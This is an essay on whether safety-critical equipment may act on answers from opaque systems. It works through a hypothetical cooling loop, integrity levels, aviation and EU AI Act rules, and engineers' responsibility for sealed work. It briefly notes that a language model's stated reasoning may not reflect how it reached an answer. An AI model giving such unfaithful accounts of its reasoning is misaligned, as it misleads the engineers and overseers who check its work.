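# Relying on unexplained computer answers in safety-critical engineering

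## What is missing when a system gives only the answer

An opaque system is a computer system whose answers people can see but cannot trace back to how they were produced. Examples include trained neural networks, software bought without its source code, and old programs that have become too complex for anyone to understand. Such systems matter most in safety-critical engineering, which deals with equipment whose failure can injure people, harm the environment or wreck the equipment itself. There, an answer may directly control a pump or valve, and often nobody can undo the effects of a wrong answer.

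An opaque system does not show how it actually reached an answer in a way that a competent person can check. The answer can still be correct, but someone has to decide in advance whether equipment may act on answers the system has not produced yet.

### A cooling loop

In a hypothetical plant, flowing water cools a machine that gives off 2.0 MW of heat. The water may warm by no more than 10 K (10 °C) between inlet and outlet. An opaque program reads the heat load and the permitted temperature rise, then sends a flow rate directly to the pump's controller.

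An engineer can find the correct flow by hand. In steady running, the water takes up each second as much heat as the machine gives off:

Q = m × c × ΔT

Here Q is the heat load, m is the mass of water passing each second, ΔT is the rise in temperature, and c is the specific heat of water, the energy that warms one kilogram by one kelvin: 4.186 kJ/(kg K). A load of 2.0 MW is 2000 kJ per second, so

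m = 2000 / (4.186 × 10) = 47.8 kg/s

A larger flow wastes pumping power, and a smaller one lets the water warm by more than the 10 K limit. At 40 kg/s, for example, it warms by 11.9 K. The heat balance and the 10 K limit together form the specification, which defines what counts as a correct answer.

Suppose the program correctly outputs 47.8 kg/s. An engineer cannot tell from the number alone whether the program solved the heat balance, looked the value up in a table, or outputs 47.8 kg/s whatever the load.

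### Four kinds of opacity

Some programs can be inspected line by line but are still too complex for anyone to follow. For this reason, *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI, treats transparency as a matter of degree. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to read than a statistical network with 200 nodes, but the essay leaves open whether this still holds at 100,000 of each. When a program is open to inspection but too complex to follow, the steps behind its answer are available, but people lack the time to read them. More money or a better-organised design can sometimes fix this.

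Secrecy is a different obstacle, which disclosure can remove. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that, judging by its documentation, people could understand it if its owner published it.

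Disclosure helps much less with a trained neural network, a large formula whose numerical weights are adjusted during training until its outputs match a set of examples. If such a network sets the flow in the cooling loop, the owner can publish every weight and anyone with a computer can repeat the calculation, but there may be no weight that represents the specific heat of water. An engineer would then have nothing to compare with the heat balance. MIRI quotes a 1999 description of neural networks, according to which developers can learn little from inspecting the weights about why a network produced a particular result.

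Some systems print steps they did not take. Suppose a network produces the figure 47.8 and a separate routine then writes "2000 / (4.186 × 10)" beside it. The calculation is good physics and confirms this answer, but it is no evidence of how the network will reach the next one. A language model's stated reasoning can also differ from how it reached its answer. Rudin describes the same gap in "explanation models", which people build to imitate an opaque model. If the original model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, its imitator can use race, because race correlates with both. The imitator's outputs may match the original's almost perfectly while its account of how the original works is false. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) calls such an account a how-possibly explanation, because it gives one way the black box might work.

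### What the working is for

The most obvious reason to show working is that other people can find mistakes in it. If the program had output 4.78 kg/s, a colleague with the heat balance in front of her would spot the misplaced decimal point in seconds. Visible working also helps people find errors in the inputs. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, and Rudin notes that if people mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. (If the errors are independent, the share is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%.) She also worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team made larger gains when it could read a model, find a false assumption or a fault in the data, and fix it.

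Seeing the calculation also lets engineers recognize when an answer no longer applies. The heat balance uses 4.186 kJ/(kg K), the specific heat of water. If the operators add antifreeze and the specific heat of the mixture falls to 3.7 kJ/(kg K), anyone who has seen the calculation knows that the flow must rise to 54.1 kg/s. Someone who has seen only "47.8" has no reason to think that antifreeze matters, and if the flow stays the same, the coolant will warm by 11.3 K. According to a 1993 paper by Fox that MIRI quotes, strong design theory gives older branches of engineering this advantage, because designers can predict failure modes and performance limits before they build anything. Rudin gives the contrasting example of a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of machine. Such a network may perform well at first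 but become less accurate when the hospital buys new equipment.

Lastly, showing the working lets somebody take responsibility for the answer. An engineer who signs off a flow setting vouches for it, but without the working she can vouch only for the program's past record. She will also struggle to combine its answer with information the program lacks. In Rudin's courtroom example, COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to add it by some unstated method, and many judges may not know that it is missing. An operator who knows that a filter is half blocked has the same problem if he cannot tell whether the program's answer already allows for it. Rudin adds that a company can profit from selling an opaque model without bearing the consequences of its individual errors.

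### Tested performance or models people can understand

One answer is that good test results are enough. The philosopher Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defends a general version called computational reliabilism, which holds that people have good grounds to believe an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, whether or not anyone can see how the algorithm works. *Grounds for trust* (2019), an earlier defence of the view for computer simulations, gives the example of a man who rightly believes that 2 + 2 = 4 because counting small numbers is usually a reliable process, and who needs no theory of arithmetic to do so. The paper asks for results that are trustworthy "most of the time". That is far too weak for safety equipment, which must meet integrity levels (grades that limit how often a function may fail dangerously). But a reliabilist can require greater reliability and still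 hold that reliability is enough.

Engineers arguably rely on unexplained answers already. They take the properties of steam from tables they could not compute, and they run code through compilers they have never read. For heat transfer in a pipe, many use the Dittus–Boelter formula, Nu = 0.023 Re^0.8 Pr^0.4, which relates three dimensionless numbers for heat transfer, flow and fluid properties. Its factor of 0.023 comes from fitting measurements. In *Stop worrying and love the black box*, an essay on engineering education, Downey thinks this is mostly fine. He says many tools are accurate for all relevant problems, and knowing how they work adds nothing. Others sometimes fail badly, but even then users often need to know how to recognize the failure and what to do next more than they need the theory. He grants that people sometimes do have to understand how a tool works, but thinks teachers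 overestimate how often.

These precedents support less than they seem to. The user of a steam table has not derived it, but other people have, and anyone who doubts an entry can recompute it. A compiler is a program that people wrote and can debug. In both cases the engineer relies on somebody else's working, whereas an unexplained answer comes with none. Dittus–Boelter is the better precedent, since nobody needs a derivation of its coefficient, 0.023, to use it. But the formula fits on one line, so anyone can see that it is smooth and has no hidden exceptions, and textbooks state the range in which it applies (turbulent flow, with Re above roughly 10,000). For a large opaque program, someone has to establish that range, and nobody can see at a glance whether its output varies smoothly.

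The case for testing is also moral, because refusing an opaque system that makes fewer errors means accepting more errors, which in medicine can harm patients. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, argue against the charge that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice". Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, take a middle position. They put reliable but inscrutable systems in a separate category, "valid-opaque", and would govern them through testing before and after deployment, outside auditors and fallback procedures such as human oversight. They also warn that validation must not become an excuse for opacity where explanation is practical.

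Rudin rejects the premise that a model must be less accurate if people can understand it. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful quantities and are properly prepared, simple models usually do about as well as complex ones. Her best-known evidence is a rival to COMPAS that a learning algorithm produced from Florida records. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. For certain high-stakes decisions, she suggests a rule against deploying a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would make sellers report how well interpretable models do on the same task. She concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and more computation to build.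 She also says she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a black box, but this reflects one researcher's experience, though a wide one.

Under Rudin's rule, engineers would reject the opaque program for the cooling loop because a one-line formula does the job. That seems right. A network that estimates from a pump's sound whether its bearings are about to fail is harder to reject, because no one-line formula does this as well.

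Later work has not settled the matter. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives Rudin's position a theoretical basis in the "Rashomon effect", which means that for many datasets, many different models fit about equally well, so there is a fair chance that at least one is readable. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) adds that simple models are easier to recalibrate when conditions shift, but acknowledges that its evidence covers only fields with published tests under such shifts. On the other side, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost when a black box is replaced by a predictor rebuilt from its explanations, and found the loss small on its datasets. The same paper also reports an error that should concern anyone who relies on explanation software. During development, code that read the wrong one of two stored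 results reversed every local explanation, and the rebuilt predictor did worse than guessing the average. The researchers caught the error and now test the tool on a black box whose true direction of response they already know.

A person may also believe an answer without being entitled to act on it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues use this distinction in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021) to criticize an earlier paper in which Durán and a co-author defended opaque medical systems. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes the related point that reliability is a property of a model's overall track record, and that the people affected by a single decision usually lack the expertise to assess it. In practice, an engineer must sign off on a new answer when the record covers only past ones.

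### Many rules fit the same answers

The Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well, helps someone who is looking for a readable model. But it also means that someone who has only a record of correct answers cannot tell which of the models that fit the record the system uses.

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the sharpest version in 1982. Define an operation called "quus":

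x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has a perfect record at addition and an equally perfect record at quus. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. Kripke was after something deeper than testing, namely whether any fact about a person's past settles what he means by "plus". But the example carries over to machines without strain. If f is the correct rule and the tests used the inputs x₁ to xₙ, then

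g(x) = f(x) + k(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ)

passes every test for any value of k, since one of the brackets is zero at each tested input. So infinitely many wrong rules share the correct rule's record.

Suppose the cooling program follows the heat balance up to 2.4 MW and outputs 5 kg/s above that, and suppose the tests stopped at 2.4 MW. At 2.5 MW the correct flow is 59.7 kg/s. At 5 kg/s the heat balance gives a temperature rise of 119 K, and at ordinary pressure the water would boil before warming that much. Nobody would write this rule on purpose, but real software can fail in similar ways, for example where a lookup table ends or in a branch for a rare condition that no one ever ran.

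Engineers can reasonably reply that they approve a program only for an operating domain, which is a stated range of inputs and conditions, and that they test it inside that range. If the plant trips at 2.4 MW, the program's output at 2.5 MW does not matter in practice. Engineers also have physical reasons to expect continuity inside the domain. The required flow is proportional to the load, and the water's behavior does not change abruptly between 2.0 and 2.1 MW.

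That reply removes the quirk beyond the last test, but it does less about quirks between tests. Thermodynamics governs how the water behaves but doesn't constrain the program's answers. The program could still give correct answers at 2.0 and 2.1 MW and a wildly wrong one at 2.05 MW.

Finitely many tests could cover the whole interval if engineers knew one modest fact about the inside of the program. Suppose its designers have built it so that the output can never fall as the load rises, a constraint that Rudin places at the lightly constrained end of a spectrum of interpretable models. The correct flows at 2.0 and 2.1 MW are 47.8 and 50.2 kg/s. If the program gets both right, its answer at any load in between must lie between those two figures, as must the correct answer, so the error cannot exceed 2.4 kg/s, or about 5%. Engineers would not need the program's full working for this, but they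 would need some knowledge of its structure, which no number of correct answers could supply.

Testing alone gets harder as the number of inputs grows, and there are also statistical limits to what a clean record can prove. A program that reads twelve sensors, each with ten possible settings, has 10¹² combinations of inputs, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 32 years. Success on a standard benchmark does not make up for incomplete testing. *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate* (2020) examines the common task framework, in which research teams compete on shared data and a referee scores them on data held back, and finds that it gives no foundation for deploying an algorithm in the real world. Choosing which twelve sensors to use also involves a judgment about what matters. If none of them measures the specific heat of the coolant, the program could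 pass all 10¹² tests and still give wrong answers once someone adds antifreeze, which changes the specific heat.

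## What the rules ask before an answer may be relied on

An opaque system needs stronger evidence when a wrong answer could do more harm, so engineers start with the harm and work back to the software. In a hazard analysis, a team lists the ways the equipment could hurt someone, judges how bad each would be and sets a limit on how often each may happen.

For the cooling loop, the main hazard is too little flow. Suppose the machine then overheats, a hose bursts and scalding water kills a technician. Suppose also that the owner will accept such a death no more than once in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ per year. The figure is hypothetical, but companies do write down criteria like it. Technicians spend a tenth of the time in the room, so the owner can accept a burst hose ten times as often, at 10⁻⁴ per year. If every dangerously low flow bursts a hose, then with 8,760 hours in a year the program may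 command one at a rate of at most

10⁻⁴ / 8760 = 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

### Failure targets

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, sorts failure rates into four integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, on two scales. For protection that acts at most once a year, such as an emergency trip, it limits the chance of failure when the protection is needed. For a function that acts more often or continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour.

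| Integrity level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Where the cooling loop falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | The program, with nothing behind it |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | A separate trip, if the program gets no safety credit |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | The program, backed by a trip that fails once in 200 demands |

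On its own, the program needs SIL 3, which is hard to meet even for software that people can read. Most plants would add a trip, such as a separate thermostat that shuts the machine down when the outlet water gets too hot. If the trip fails once in 200 demands, the program can be allowed to err 200 times as often. SIL 1 is then enough, because the allowed rate is 0.02 errors a year, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

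The owner can also claim no safety credit for the program. IEC 61508 lets designers leave an ordinary control system outside the safety function if they assume that it fails dangerously at least 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in eleven years. They still need grounds for thinking it fails no more often than they assume. The trip must then fail no more than once in about 880 demands, which puts it in SIL 2, and the program needs no integrity level. This arithmetic assumes that the trip has its own sensor and that no single fault disables both the trip and the program.

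Failure rates describe worn relays better than software. A relay fails at a random moment, whereas a program with a bad entry at 2.05 MW gives the same wrong flow every time the load reaches 2.05 MW, so how often it fails depends on how often the plant runs at that load. IEC 61508 classes such errors as systematic failures. For software, the integrity level mainly determines which design, review and test methods the developers must use, because careful methods are expected to leave fewer mistakes. Many of those methods involve people reading the design, so the owner of an opaque program has to find other evidence. Testing alone would take impractically long to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

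Aviation's best-known target is at the edge of SIL 4. A catastrophic failure condition, normally meaning the loss of the aircraft and many deaths, must have a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. AMC 25.1309, the European guidance on large aeroplanes, explains where the number comes from. Historically there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted system failures in new designs to cause serious accidents no more often than that, or 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. They assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

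The hazard analysis gives each piece of aircraft software a design assurance level (DAL), and nobody has to show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, B for hazardous conditions (limited to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour), C for major ones (10⁻⁵) and D for minor ones. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. Several objectives at the higher levels concern structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Engineers learn almost nothing about a neural network from this measure. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage.

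### Arguing that the equipment meets its target

In many industries, engineers use a safety case to explain why they think equipment meets its target. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. A common layout separates claims, which are statements that can be true or false, from the evidence for them, such as test results or maintenance records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims.

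A safety case for the cooling loop could start from the claim that the loop kills someone no more than once in 100,000 years. Four smaller claims would support it:

- At loads up to 2.4 MW, the program commands a dangerously low flow no more than 0.02 times a year.
- The trip fails no more than once in 200 demands.
- Technicians spend no more than a tenth of the time in the room.
- No single fault makes the program and the trip fail together.

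The engineer then multiplies the three figures to get 0.02 × 1/200 × 1/10 = 10⁻⁵ per year. Test records can support the claim about the trip, a door log can support the claim about the technicians, and wiring drawings can support part of the claim about shared faults. For the program, she would normally offer the heat balance and a review of the code that computes it. If the program is opaque, she has neither, and the calculated figure is only as reliable as whatever she offers instead.

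Lee and colleagues argue that a traditional safety case is harder to make for AI because developers discover what a large model can do after they have trained it, evaluators may lack a settled right answer to compare with, and a supplier can change a model without the owner's control. Lee and colleagues expect safety arguments for such systems to depend more on statistics and comparison with existing systems, and less on deduction from a design. They mainly have generative and general-purpose models in mind, though. A fixed network in a pump controller is an easier case because the heat balance supplies the right answer and the owner can refuse updates, but it is still impossible to deduce the network's next output from its design.

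### When a tool needs qualification

A program that controls the pump directly is part of the equipment. Different rules apply when engineers use an opaque program at their desks. Suppose the program calculates flows for a hundred heat loads, and an engineer copies them into a table in an ordinary controller. The program is then a tool, and she has to find out whether it needs tool qualification, which is the evidence a standard requires before anyone may use a tool's output without checking it separately.

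She first asks whether an error in the tool could enter the equipment or hide an error already there. Here it could enter the equipment, because a wrong flow in the table would go straight to the pump. Then she asks whether a later step would catch it. Recalculating all hundred flows from the heat balance would reveal a wrong entry, but if she recalculates only five, any of the other ninety-five could be wrong without her noticing. If a later step could miss errors, she asks how much harm they could do, because this decides how much she must know about the tool.

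The main standards build on the same questions but combine them differently.

| Standard | How users grade a tool | Lightest case | Heaviest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-330 (aircraft) | By whether someone verifies the output, what kind of error the tool could cause, and the software's level | Someone verifies the output: no qualification | TQL-1: unverified output becomes part of level A software |
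| ISO 26262-8 (road vehicles) | By the tool's possible impact and the chance of catching its errors | TCL1: no impact, or a high chance of catching errors; no qualification | TCL3: possible impact and a low chance of catching errors |
| IEC 61508 (general industry) | By what the tool's output feeds into | T1: output cannot affect the running software, as with a text editor | T3: output feeds into the running software, as with a compiler |

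If the engineer checks every entry, she doesn't have to qualify her program under DO-178C or ISO 26262. IEC 61508 puts the program in class T3 whether or not she checks, because its output goes into the controller. She must then show that the program conforms to its documentation or, if she can't, take effective measures against its errors. Recalculating every entry should count as such a measure.

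The level matters a great deal for an opaque tool. DO-330 has five levels. At the lightest, TQL-5, users test the tool against the requirements for its intended use and don't need its developer's design documents. This is the usual level for a tool that could only fail to detect an error. At TQL-1, the developer has to supply requirements, design and code, and trace each to the next. Trained models cannot easily meet this requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies drafting an aviation standard for machine learning, notes that people cannot trace a machine-made low-level design directly to the functions it should serve. An opaque tool can therefore look for mistakes in flight software, but it can hardly write level A code unless somebody verifies everything it writes.

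The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applied similar logic to AI in a September 2026 paper for an International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. EASA (2026) proposes a risk-based filter, adapted to each domain, for AI tools that approved organisations use. A tool may not need qualification if people "fully and independently" verify its outputs. If they rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

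For the flow table, checking five entries out of a hundred is not full verification, and running a second copy of the same program is not independent verification. The paper is not binding, and EASA describes it as a contribution to international exchange. The details are still to come. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of work in a phase running from 2024 to 2027.

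### What aviation asks of machine learning

A rule for tools is not enough when learned software runs on an aircraft or helps to control air traffic. Aviation authorities and standards bodies have been writing rules for such software for several years, but none of the three newest documents is final.

EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment containing draft specifications for trustworthy AI, on 10 November 2025. EASA intends the specifications first for the aviation domains named in the EU's AI Act and later perhaps for others. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) gave the comment period as three months. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that the industry was still waiting for EASA's responses in September. A second notice will connect the general specifications to each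 domain's existing rules.

EASA also publishes a concept paper on the evidence it expects from applicants while the rules are unfinished. The latest final version, Issue 02 of March 2024, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that share work with people or act under their oversight (Level 2). EASA released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation" (Level 3), in which the human user may be remote or absent. If the cooling program were an aircraft system, it would probably be Level 3, because it sets the pump without anyone's approval.

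The third document is the joint draft standard ED-324/ARP6983. Publication had been planned for June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's working group page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

#### Explainability

EASA's definition of explainability is less demanding than the word suggests. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, under Issue 02, a system must be able to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how it produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. What counts as suitable depends on the reader. Developers and certifiers need enough to trace and justify the model's behaviour, while pilots and controllers need enough to interpret an output and decide what to do with it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) also includes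 explanation after the event, which organisations use for governance and maintenance.

Some of the objectives are concrete. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin of en route UK airspace* (2026) applies them to AI agents that direct simulated air traffic. The logs must be complete, easy to retrieve and detailed enough to reveal deviations. People need information about the agents' goals, and the developers must show that the agents' explanations are valid. To show this, the framework relies on experts who assess the agents' planning. These experts can judge the plans displayed to them, but not how the agents arrived at those plans.

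EASA does not require a full account of how a model reached its answer. Applicants can choose a more readable type of model, extract rules from a network, or use heatmaps that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the result. When a model's internal logic cannot be fully understood, Bezzecchi and colleagues write, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. In its paper for the ICAO conference, EASA likewise asks for explanation that is "fit for the safety and operational context".

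The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the proposed rules, it calls black-box systems unsuitable for use on board, in air traffic control or in maintenance if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. A large neural network would fail that test however well it performed, whereas EASA would allow it for some functions, with compensating measures. EASA's position seems more workable, because the association's test would also exclude a network whose every output a simple program could check. But pilots have reason to worry about what "additional measures" will mean in practice, because applicants will propose them and have an interest in keeping them cheap.

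The draft ED-324/ARP6983 contains less about explanation. Its first issue excludes human factors, so it will not specify what a pilot should see. In the presentation of the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE judge the safety of machine learning by its performance against set thresholds.

#### Other evidence, and a ceiling

EASA uses what it calls learning assurance to compensate for missing insight into how a model reaches its answers. Applicants must show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well on new inputs and tolerates small disturbances. Under objective LM-04, they must also give a numerical limit on how far performance may fall on inputs the model has never seen. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes, as EASA itself acknowledges, that the limits from statistical learning theory are usually too loose to be useful for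 large networks. Proposed Issue 03 keeps LM-04 and splits it into an a priori and an a posteriori part.

Applicants must also show that there are no safety gaps inside the operating domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one method that EASA suggests, which is to divide the range of inputs into small boxes and check how much data each box contains and how stable the model is there. This is easy for the cooling program, whose only input is heat load, but most of the boxes will contain no data for a program that reads twelve sensors.

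Because this evidence is still weak, regulators also limit what learned software may do. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first exclude machine learning from level A and B items and accept only models that developers train offline on labelled examples. The draft joint standard also stops at level C, so applicants cannot use it if the hazard analysis gives a higher level. For now, neither route lets a neural network perform a function whose failure could by itself bring down an aircraft. These limits remain even though researchers have proved useful properties of small collision-avoidance networks and EASA is looking at formal proof and run-time monitors as possible evidence.

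In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has preferred to learn from individual projects. It agreed a means of compliance with Collins Aerospace for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins deliberately chose an easy case. The function is only advisory and is rated level D, and the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so the engineers presumably had correct answers to compare its output with. The FAA did not relax its usual assurance requirements for the network. One of the three authors who describe the project works for Collins.

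The FAA has doubts about the draft ED-324/ARP6983 because it focuses more on how developers build a model than on the model they deliver. The FAA would rather have applicants measure the finished model: its precision, its behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, its expected error, the confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and how completely the data cover the domain. Applicants can measure all of these without knowing how the network computes its outputs. The FAA's roadmap includes a principle about human understanding, but in Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary it is satisfied if people can either understand or oversee the AI's decisions.

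### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across industries and has its own requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, providers must make such a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system while it runs. Those people need to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware that they may trust it too readily, and be able to ignore its output or stop it.

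Neither article requires a provider to show how an answer was reached. A provider could satisfy much of Article 13 for the cooling program by stating the permitted range of heat loads, the assumed coolant and the largest error found in tests. Article 14 is harder to satisfy, because an operator with a stop button but no independent idea of the correct flow has no good way to decide when to press it. She would need at least the heat balance or a reading of the outlet temperature.

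The EU has postponed both articles. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists by name, and the later one to AI inside products that already have their own EU safety laws. The listed uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A cooling loop at a public power station might therefore count, while one in a private factory probably would not unless product law brings it in. For aircraft, the Act instead amends the basic aviation regulation, and EASA is translating the requirements into aviation rules through NPA 2025-07.

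### The engineer who signs

In the United States, a licensed engineer who seals a drawing or report takes personal responsibility for it. State law allows her to seal it only if she was in "responsible charge" of the work. In Case 24-2, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered what this means for AI. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* sets out the case in full.

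The case concerns "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer whose mentor, who used to review the drafts, has just retired. A client wants a report on a groundwater contaminant and a set of plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A uses unfamiliar AI software for both. The engineer checks the report's key facts against journal articles, searches it for copied phrases and edits the text, but gives the plans only a cursory look. The client finds the report acceptable apart from its uneven style, but the plans contain misaligned dimensions and omit safety features that local regulations require.

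The board found the use of AI for the report partly ethical, because Engineer A was competent and had checked the text thoroughly. It objected that the engineer had put the client's private information into the software without permission and had left out technical citations. (The board assumed that entering data into "open-source" software amounts to publishing it, which is doubtful because anyone can run such software on a private computer.) The board did not consider using AI for the plans unethical in itself, but it found it unethical to seal them after so little review, because Engineer A had failed to keep responsible charge. It concluded that an engineer has no duty to tell the client about using AI unless the contract requires it, although it had said in its discussion that AI's large role warranted disclosure.

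The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, which licenses engineers in that state, went further in July 2025 with its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. An engineer who uses AI must oversee all input data, "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program", and make sure she can fully understand the results. She should keep records of inputs, outputs and validation, and should not use AI on work in which she lacks established competence.

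#### Responsible charge without the derivation

There is a good case that an engineer cannot be in responsible charge of a result if she cannot follow its derivation. NSPE defines responsible charge as active engagement from conception to completion, and states that reviewing drawings afterwards, without involvement in the design, does not qualify. An engineer who receives "47.8 kg/s" from an opaque program had no part in producing it. She can accept or reject the number, but on this view an inspector could do the same without having designed the loop.

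The opposite case starts from North Carolina's requirement that an engineer understand and reproduce the *output*. She can do that for the cooling loop with the heat balance, whatever happened inside the program. The guidelines call for independence only from AI programs, so she could presumably use conventional software for a calculation too long to do by hand. NSPE's board has accepted sealed drawings from computer-aided design systems since its Case 90-6, about 35 years ago, and few of the engineers who used those systems can have known how the code worked. In Case 24-2 the board compares AI to an intern. The engineer sets the constraints, challenges the proposal and accepts it only once she is satisfied that it is right. She cannot see an intern's thoughts either, but an intern can answer questions about a calculation, whereas a program's stated reasoning may not be how it reached the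 answer.

The second reading fits the texts better and gives a usable test, which is whether the engineer has her own derivation of the answer, even if it differs from the machine's. She has one for the cooling loop, but not when a network predicts bearing failure from the sound of a pump. She can have a mechanic open the pump, which would test the prediction without reproducing it. Under North Carolina's wording, she could use the network to decide which pump to inspect, but she could not seal a report whose conclusion rested on its prediction alone.

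A program that sets the flow by itself raises a further problem. It will produce most of its answers after the engineer has signed, so she cannot review them beforehand. She can take charge of the arrangements around the program, including the specification, the operating domain, the trip and the evidence in the safety case. It is unclear whether a licensing board would accept that as responsible charge, because both boards were writing about reports, plans and similar work that an engineer can examine before she seals it.

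## Matching units, reference points and arithmetic to the equipment

An engineer who takes charge of the arrangements around an opaque program has to make sure that each number means the same thing where it leaves the program and where it enters the controller. For a heat load of 2.0 MW, the cooling program correctly calculates 47.8 kg/s. A litre of water weighs about a kilogram and a US gallon holds 3.785 litres, so this is 2,867 litres a minute, or about 757 US gallons a minute. Suppose the program works in gallons and sends the bare number 757, and the controller treats it as litres a minute. The pump then delivers 757 / 60 = 12.6 kg/s, and the water warms by

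ΔT = 2000 / (4.186 × 12.6) = 38 K

instead of 10 K. The program chose the right flow and the pump delivered exactly 757 litres a minute, so a test of either one alone would find nothing wrong.

The two differ in a convention, a choice of unit, sign, reference point, definition or number format that connected systems must share. The mathematics used by a machine that learned from data cannot differ in any serious sense from the mathematics the rest of the plant relies on. But two systems can write the same quantity differently, use one word for two operations, or round their results differently, and any of these can wreck equipment.

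### Units

Large unit errors are usually easy to notice. If the water enters at 20 °C and warms by 38 K, it leaves at 58 °C, and the separate trip should shut the machine down. A smaller error can do more damage because it can be mistaken for an equipment fault. A British gallon holds 4.546 litres, so the correct flow is also 631 British gallons a minute. If the controller treats this figure as US gallons, the pump delivers 39.8 kg/s and the water warms by 12 K. That exceeds the limit, but a worn pump or a dirty filter would have the same effect, and the operators might spend weeks checking those instead.

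A unit error can also set the trip too high. Suppose a drawing gives the trip's setting as 104 °F, which is 40 °C, and a technician types 104 into a thermostat that works in Celsius. At ordinary pressure the water will boil before the trip acts. The safety case included the claim that no single fault makes the program and the trip fail together, but mixing units at a site can make both fail even if they share no wiring.

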